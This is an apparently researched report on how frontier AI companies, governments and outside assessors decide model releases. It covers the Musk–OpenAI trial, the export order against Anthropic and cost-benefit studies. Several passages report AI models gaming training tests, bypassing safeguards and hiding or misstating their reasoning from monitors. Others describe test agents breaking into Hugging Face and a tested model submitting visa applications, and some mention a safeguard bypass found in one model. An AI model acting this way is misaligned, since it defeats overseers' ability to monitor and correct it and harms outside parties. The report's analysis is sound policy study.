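Musk accepted part of OpenAI's case against him. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI has that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's own lawyers, said that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but accepted that this was a "speculative opinion".

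Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about an argument with Musk at a staff meeting in 2018. Musk was worried that Google's DeepMind would build artificial general intelligence first and proposed racing ahead, which Achiam thought was "obviously unsafe and reckless". Achiam said Musk then called him a jackass, which Musk denied. Achiam's testimony suggests that fear of a less trustworthy rival can make people rush even when safety is their stated reason for competing. Achiam had millions of dollars in OpenAI shares, so he too had something to gain.

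None of this shows how xAI decided to release Grok's image tools. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that the images had not come up in the trial's first week. Google DeepMind and Meta were not defendants, so their executives had no need to defend their releases at the trial, and their silence doesn't mean that their staff agree about releases.

### People who resigned or spoke publicly

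Named statements outside court are easier to check than anonymous ones, but most are about a company's direction rather than a particular model. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and promised to do it. The company dissolved Leike's team anyway, and he joined Anthropic.

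Anthropic staff have since given similar warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, responded that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, these aren't simply disputes between worried researchers and indifferent executives. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The first reason concerns the company's own costs. The second could be a sincere concern for everyone, but it also repeats the familiar argument about marginal risk.

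Some critics still work at AI companies. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of a petition called Pacing the Frontier that the speed of AI development puts pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety". A current employee who writes this under their own name has more to lose than someone who has already resigned. But neither Hadfield nor the other critics identified a release that should not have gone ahead, so readers can't check their criticism against a particular decision.

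### Shorter tests and models too dangerous to release

Anonymous sources can be more specific because they can discuss confidential work. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check its newest models, compared with months for earlier models. Some of the newspaper's sources feared that OpenAI would miss serious dangers in its rush to compete. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

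Both accounts could be accurate. In an afternoon, a computer can run a set of questions that once took staff a month, but a person may need weeks to find a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Without knowing what the longer tests used to find, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI gave up.

By August 2026, researchers had grown more concerned. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion had changed how the companies thought about building larger models safely. OpenAI slowed Astra's release that month. Worried staff might have hoped for this, but test results and bad publicity also gave management reasons to slow the release.

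The most extensive account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely.

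The sources gave two main technical reasons. Companies train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hide or misstate their reasoning, which makes monitoring less useful. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely.

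A third option was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products based on them. That would stop criminals from using the models directly, but two companies would have tools nobody else had, and they would decide which hospitals, scientists or governments benefited. This option could be profitable, because a company can sell a model's discoveries without selling access to the model. Stopping training would cost the companies much more, so it would be far better evidence that they had put other people's safety first.

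Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. This is a good answer to people who equate caution with not releasing a model, but a company can withhold a model without sacrificing much, as Model 2 showed.

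OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and neither response rules that out. Several also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. They were worried about a future choice, though, and Mills doesn't describe a case in which an executive overruled staff and released one of these models.

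| Dispute | What objectors said was at stake | The other side's reason | Who prevailed | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | The board's ability to oversee the company | None given in the testimony reported here | Management | None |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Whether directors could trust what Altman told them | Altman said the safety board had approved them | Unclear | Unknown |
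| GPT-4 in India | A precedent for riskier models | None given in the testimony reported here | Microsoft, by acting first | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | A safety procedure and Murati's authority | Altman said lawyers thought a review unnecessary | Murati, by her account | A review, with no known change to the model |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Dangers to the public that testers might miss | OpenAI said its tests were more efficient | Management | None known |
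| Unreleased models, 2026 | Loss of human control | Sources feared a profit motive; the companies promised caution | Undecided | Models still unreleased in November, for reasons that are hard to separate |

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* pointed out that he could also have gained by hindering a competitor. His lawyers naturally looked for episodes that made OpenAI look bad and had no reason to ask about the releases everyone agreed on.

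People who resign are also unrepresentative, because employees who think a company handles safety well are more likely to stay. Satisfied employees' accounts are less newsworthy too, so journalists hear more from unhappy ones. If a reporter finds 24 worried employees at a company of 3,000, the total number worried could be 100 or 2,000. The number of sources is therefore weak evidence of how common the opinion is.

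Other pressures keep critics quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company dropped the condition. Staff who want to keep their jobs may still hesitate to speak out, especially after the dismissals that Korbak and two colleagues said had frightened people at OpenAI. Confidentiality also prevents employees from publishing the test results that would let outsiders check a warning.

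Equity can discourage employees from criticising a release, because a delay might lower the value of their shares. But a story about secret models too powerful to release may help the company by persuading investors that it is far ahead, even if it also alarms regulators. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon's resignation over it makes that easier to believe. A dated internal objection to a particular release, with management's answer, would be much stronger evidence of whose costs the company had counted.

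## Governments, law and outside assessors

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government forced it to withdraw them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only for customers the government had approved. For about a month, officials shared a decision that companies had usually made alone. Most other outsiders who examine frontier models, including the assessors now working inside the companies, have much less power over releases.

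### The order against Anthropic

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After the government heard about the report, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter late that Friday afternoon. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

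| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence rule | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts approved organisations | Mythos 5: over 100 US companies and agencies. Fable 5: none |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the rule | Fable 5: everyone, from 1 July. Mythos 5: still only approved US organisations at first |
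| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | Everyone |

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. These results bear on Fable 5's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other models.

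A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Lutnick also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

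Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Fable 5 has much greater hacking abilities that its filters are meant to block, and a cautious official might treat one bypass as a sign of others. But Anthropic had warned at launch that it couldn't prevent every narrow bypass. It said that withdrawing models over one such bypass would stop nearly every new frontier release.

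### A new use of export law

Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Revealing such technology to a foreigner in the US can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence, and Lutnick used this power.

He relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm considered it new to treat a model itself as a controlled item and remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export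 if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can, with enough effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

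The order was also much broader than its stated reason. The rule on military intelligence concerns users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also applied to a legal assistant in Canada. A customer with Canadian employees sued on 23 June. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

Anthropic had to comply immediately, whatever a court might later decide. In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked for the order's factual basis and the technical evaluation behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but he would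 neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

### What ended the restrictions

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tried the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

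The company also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models, tell them quickly about significant ways round its safeguards, and supply computing power for government testing and research. When Lutnick partly relaxed the rule on 26 June, he cited this cooperation as well as the safeguards, and kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nobody had explained exactly how the company had addressed the original concerns. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter or the promises led him to relax the rule.

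Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. Relations with the government were already bad, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

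Customers bore much of the burden. They lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and the new filter interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did. Foreign defenders waited longer for Mythos 5. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

### GPT-5.6 and a permission nobody gave

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked it to limit the release, according to Quartz (2026). The preview went to about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

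OpenAI accepted because it thought this was the quickest route to a wider release. It also said publicly that it didn't want the arrangement to become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made many changes during the talks (Fortune, 2026). The general release came 13 days after the preview.

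A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The text of the president's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), supports this. The order sets up a voluntary review, and the section creating it may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

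But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the government shutting down its main rival's best models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. A company can refuse such a request, but it would be taking a large risk with its product.

Under the June order, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough for review. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had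 no plans to publish it later. OpenAI put its next model, Astra, through a voluntary review before releasing it in September, but a hospital still can't find out what Astra had to pass. Altman called the process "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### Whose safety the government had in mind

Governments have good reasons to be involved. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about who is trying to break into American systems, and officials don't earn revenue from a launch. A government can also apply the same rule to every company in its jurisdiction, so that a careful one doesn't fall behind. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so in this case officials formally weighed a danger that the company was handling outside its main rules.

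The June order also instructs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A company might overlook these organizations. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If agencies carry out the order well, it could help many of the defenders who had no access to Mythos Preview in April.

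Critics objected mainly that the process was improvised. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until somebody wrote a standard. That was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became generally available within weeks, but his complaint about the missing standard still holds.

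Without published criteria or an appeal, officials could also favour some companies over others. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi points out that the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 count against the suspicion that officials simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, but still calls the policy "maximally terrible" because the White House could decide case by case without having to give reasons.

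The government also had a narrow idea of the public. The organisations approved for Mythos 5 in June were American, although a hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as one in Chicago. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating access as a matter of national security leaves the decision to a small group and gives most people, including those in allied countries, little say. It also predicts that countries that can lose access to a model overnight will rely more on their own models or on ones with published weights, many of them Chinese. If they do, the restrictions could move users to models that nobody can switch off.

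Officials gave hacking and hostile states as their reasons. They did not mention fraud, emotional dependence or fake intimate images, and they seem to have given little weight to foreign customers' losses. Some secrecy is justified because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, but that risk doesn't explain why the rules on confidentiality, timing and the choice of partners are kept secret.

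A review before release also does little to control how a company uses its models internally. thezvi observed that the new policy slowed releases but not development. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July with the government's agreement. The attack on Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model peaked two to four days later. Officials had spent weeks considering who could buy the model, but the people most immediately at risk were outsiders who knew nothing about the tests.

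### What the main laws require

Companies also have to follow laws that apply to every large developer.

| Law | What a company must do by the time of release | Can the authorities block the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that sign its Code of Practice | Judge in writing that the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report that includes its risk assessments | No |
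| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish similar information | No |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs that chapter sets out in advance how much of each serious risk it would accept. It then tests the model and records whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead.

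The company still makes the judgment but has to explain it to a regulator. RUSI notes that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and bring in independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, the European Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, and they can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

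The Code has already changed which harms OpenAI writes about. The company's main safety framework no longer covers persuasion, but its document for complying with Californian and European law covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines to include election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The Code requires companies to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI seems to have included manipulation because a regulator asked about it, which suggests that outsiders can add to the harms a company considers even without a veto.

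California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' part in them. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, which the federal review of GPT-5.6 did little to control. But the law doesn't let the state stop a release because it disagrees with the company about the risk. A company could honestly report a high risk and still release the model if its own framework allowed it.

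The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

Penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York will be able to fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the AI Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. If such a company responds mainly to its own costs, the European fine would influence it far more than the American ones, which it would hardly notice.

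### What companies do when the cost is theirs

European data protection law offers a way to check this, because companies have been subject to it for years. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by researchers at GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares the date each product became available in the EU and the UK with its US release date. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

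| | EU | UK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one version | None |

The 71-day wait applied only to the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU could use the model through the API as soon as Americans could.

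The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its rules on general-purpose models weren't yet enforceable during the period they studied.

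A model is about as dangerous in Berlin as in Boston, so when a company launches it in one and holds it back in the other, the potential cost to the company probably explains the difference better than its view of the danger does. The comparison between the EU and the UK is even more useful, because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The GovAI researchers thought the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to AI. Companies apparently respond more to the chance of a penalty than to the wording of a rule.

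In Commey's formula, χ is the share of the harm that a company bears. Data protection law raised χ for one kind of harm, and companies that had launched in the US without waiting became more careful in Europe. The study doesn't show that they would be equally careful about a harm that no law made them pay for.

It doesn't show that the delays made people better off either. Europeans went without some products, and a company might have withheld a harmless one because the law was unclear. The reasons for the delays are also hard to verify, since a company lobbying against a regulation has a reason to blame it for a delay even if the product wasn't ready. A minor update and a major new model also count equally in the percentages.

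Delays became less common. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. They cited the June order against Anthropic and suggested that American national security policy might now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

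The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they set:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

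The auditors have no deadline, and none of these milestones makes a release depend on their findings. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the first report in June. The companies also choose their own auditors. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but they can't publish their annual accounts without the auditor's opinion.

The technical controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would protect third parties such as Hugging Face. The controls follow a year of break-ins by companies' own models. Officials, like companies, seem to act fastest on harm that affects them directly. The task force took its first action after an incident involving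 the government itself, in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

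OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors who work in a company's offices can learn about a problem while there is still time to fix it. They can also compare what the company publishes with what its staff say and do, as METR did when it studied the pace of Anthropic's research.

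Neither company has given outside assessors a veto over releases. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop. If METR's staff think a release is reckless, they can tell Anthropic and write about it, but Anthropic can release the model anyway. Publishing a damaging report puts some pressure on a company, especially a listed one, but less if the most important evidence is confidential or the report comes out after the launch.

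The assessors' expertise also affects which harms the company learns about. They are well placed to notice that a model deceives its users or might break into another company's computer systems, but are less likely to estimate how many jobs would be lost because of a release.

### A shared limit

Outside checks on one company don't stop its competitors from releasing equally dangerous models. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. To exceed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web, which described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

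Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each one a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would be a minimum that no company could go below without showing that it had adequate safeguards.

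Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company could use that to make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, and so stay within the limit.

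Kaplan objects to the measure, and companies could choose a better one, such as a set of secret tests. It would be harder to agree on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The company that wants to pass the limit and its competitors have opposite interests in the answer, so someone without a product to sell would have to decide. None of the embedded assessors has that authority. A government could provide it, and could also protect the companies from competition law, which often forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. But after the events of June and July, companies would want to see the criteria first.

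## Studies that calculate the costs to everyone

In the earlier invented examples of external costs, the harm to outsiders was given. For a real release, the company and anyone who wants to check its decision have to estimate that harm. Three papers from 2026 show how they could calculate it. The papers deal mainly with hacking, partly because past cybercrime provides some figures to start from.

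### Expected harm under each kind of access

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much extra damage attackers would do each year with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis covers a company that chooses how to release the model and five tiers of attackers, from amateurs who send fake emails to the agencies of hostile states. The expected harm from each kind of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm each success causes.

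One study starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates how many attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 per cent more with it. If 12 per cent of the 16 million extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

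The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, assumes 5,000 extra attempts, a 60 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per successful attack. That comes to $12 billion of extra harm. The success rate comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries. For all ten kinds of attack together, the estimated extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through an API.

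To compare ways of releasing the model, the researchers multiply these figures by an exposure factor of 1 for public access and 2 for published weights, which the company can no longer control.

| How the company releases the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
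| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion a year, a figure they take from California's definition of a catastrophe. California applies that figure to a single incident, while the researchers add up millions of small ones, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

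Public access is far above that line, and would be even if cybercrime cost a fifth of the central estimate. It would also stay above the line if defenders cancelled out all the extra harm from the two least skilled tiers of attackers, which would still leave about $18 billion. To get down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. The researchers assume that ordinary filters leave about half of that exposure.

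The researchers estimate that access for vetted customers would cost $0.32 billion, but they don't treat this as clearly acceptable. Attackers could use front companies or stolen accounts, and if vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as the paper assumes, the total would pass $1 billion. Internal use is therefore the only option clearly below that threshold.

The exposure factors are the weakest part of the calculation, because they determine how the five options rank but are the researchers' own unsourced guesses. The factor for internal use allows for theft and dishonest staff but not for a model that attacks outsiders by itself. The paper is dated 20 July 2026, the day before OpenAI admitted that agents from its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face.

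The total also depends little on how capable the model is. Most of it comes from simple, common attacks, so the researchers estimate about $50 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated network attack. By that standard, public access to much weaker models would have been unacceptable too. The calculation leaves out the benefits of defensive uses, and it measures absolute risk, not marginal risk.

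Anterola and colleagues warn against using their numbers in release decisions without independent validation. They also propose a rule that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed set of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice in ten tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview would both have triggered the rule in April 2026. Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold at the time.

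### Whom a restriction delays

Commey also counts the costs of restricting a model. The analysis covers a laboratory that has already built a model and three groups that might use it. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model or find a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, including hospitals and small software projects, and often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

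The laboratory has four options. It can keep the model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each option for society as a whole:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit at time t, H(t) is the harm, and ρ makes later effects count for less. The term I is a one-off cost, mainly for copies of the model that nobody can recall.

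The harm from publishing a model depends partly on how long each group would otherwise wait for a comparable one. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers would wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, there is a 39 per cent chance that the attackers are still waiting and a 50 per cent chance that the defenders are. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model, and their gain can outweigh all the other effects.

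Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated the July break-in. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model with published weights that they ran themselves. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

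*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models, but accepts that any restriction must be weighed against the benefits of publication, such as independent auditing, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers.

With Commey's central figures, the best option is to give defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider input ranges.

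| Option | Score with central figures | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defenders first, then published weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Published weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Access through the company's servers | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Published weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Keeping the model on the company's servers comes out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with the narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wider ones. These shares are not probabilities, and whoever chooses the ranges strongly influences them.

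Commey's least secure assumption is that publishing weights with safeguards yields more benefit than controlled access, over four times as much each year in the central figures. Commey varies the size of that advantage but never reverses it. Controlled access comes out ahead 31.5 per cent of the time when the advantage is in the lowest quarter of its range and 6.5 per cent when it is in the highest. Someone who thought controlled access had larger benefits, perhaps because more people can use a hosted model than can run their own, could reach a different conclusion with the same formula.

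### A memorandum that names those affected

Commey's most practical proposal is a release memorandum. It would contain:

- the period over which the laboratory is judging the effects
- the groups the decision affects
- each group's chance of having a comparable ability with and without the release
- the evidence for how well each group can turn access into harm or protection
- the events that would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, people removing the safeguards, or promised protections that never arrive

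The memorandum's reasoning could then include a hospital that isn't a customer, with an estimate of how long a restriction would make it wait. The hospital wouldn't get a vote, but readers could at least see if it had been left out.

Commey's groups are people who might use the model to attack or defend. Patients whose records are stolen do neither, so their losses appear in the formula only as part of the total harm. A memorandum meant to protect third parties should list patients separately, because a hospital and its patients can lose different things.

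### Early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the option that came first in Commey's central case. It models a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory decides how many weeks the defender gets the new model before the attacker does. The defender then races to patch the same flaws that the attacker is trying to exploit.

The attacker has a shorter route. It must find a flaw and write an exploit, although it can also work backwards from a published patch. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. These are the paper's estimates of the chance that each step succeeds in a given week:

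| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
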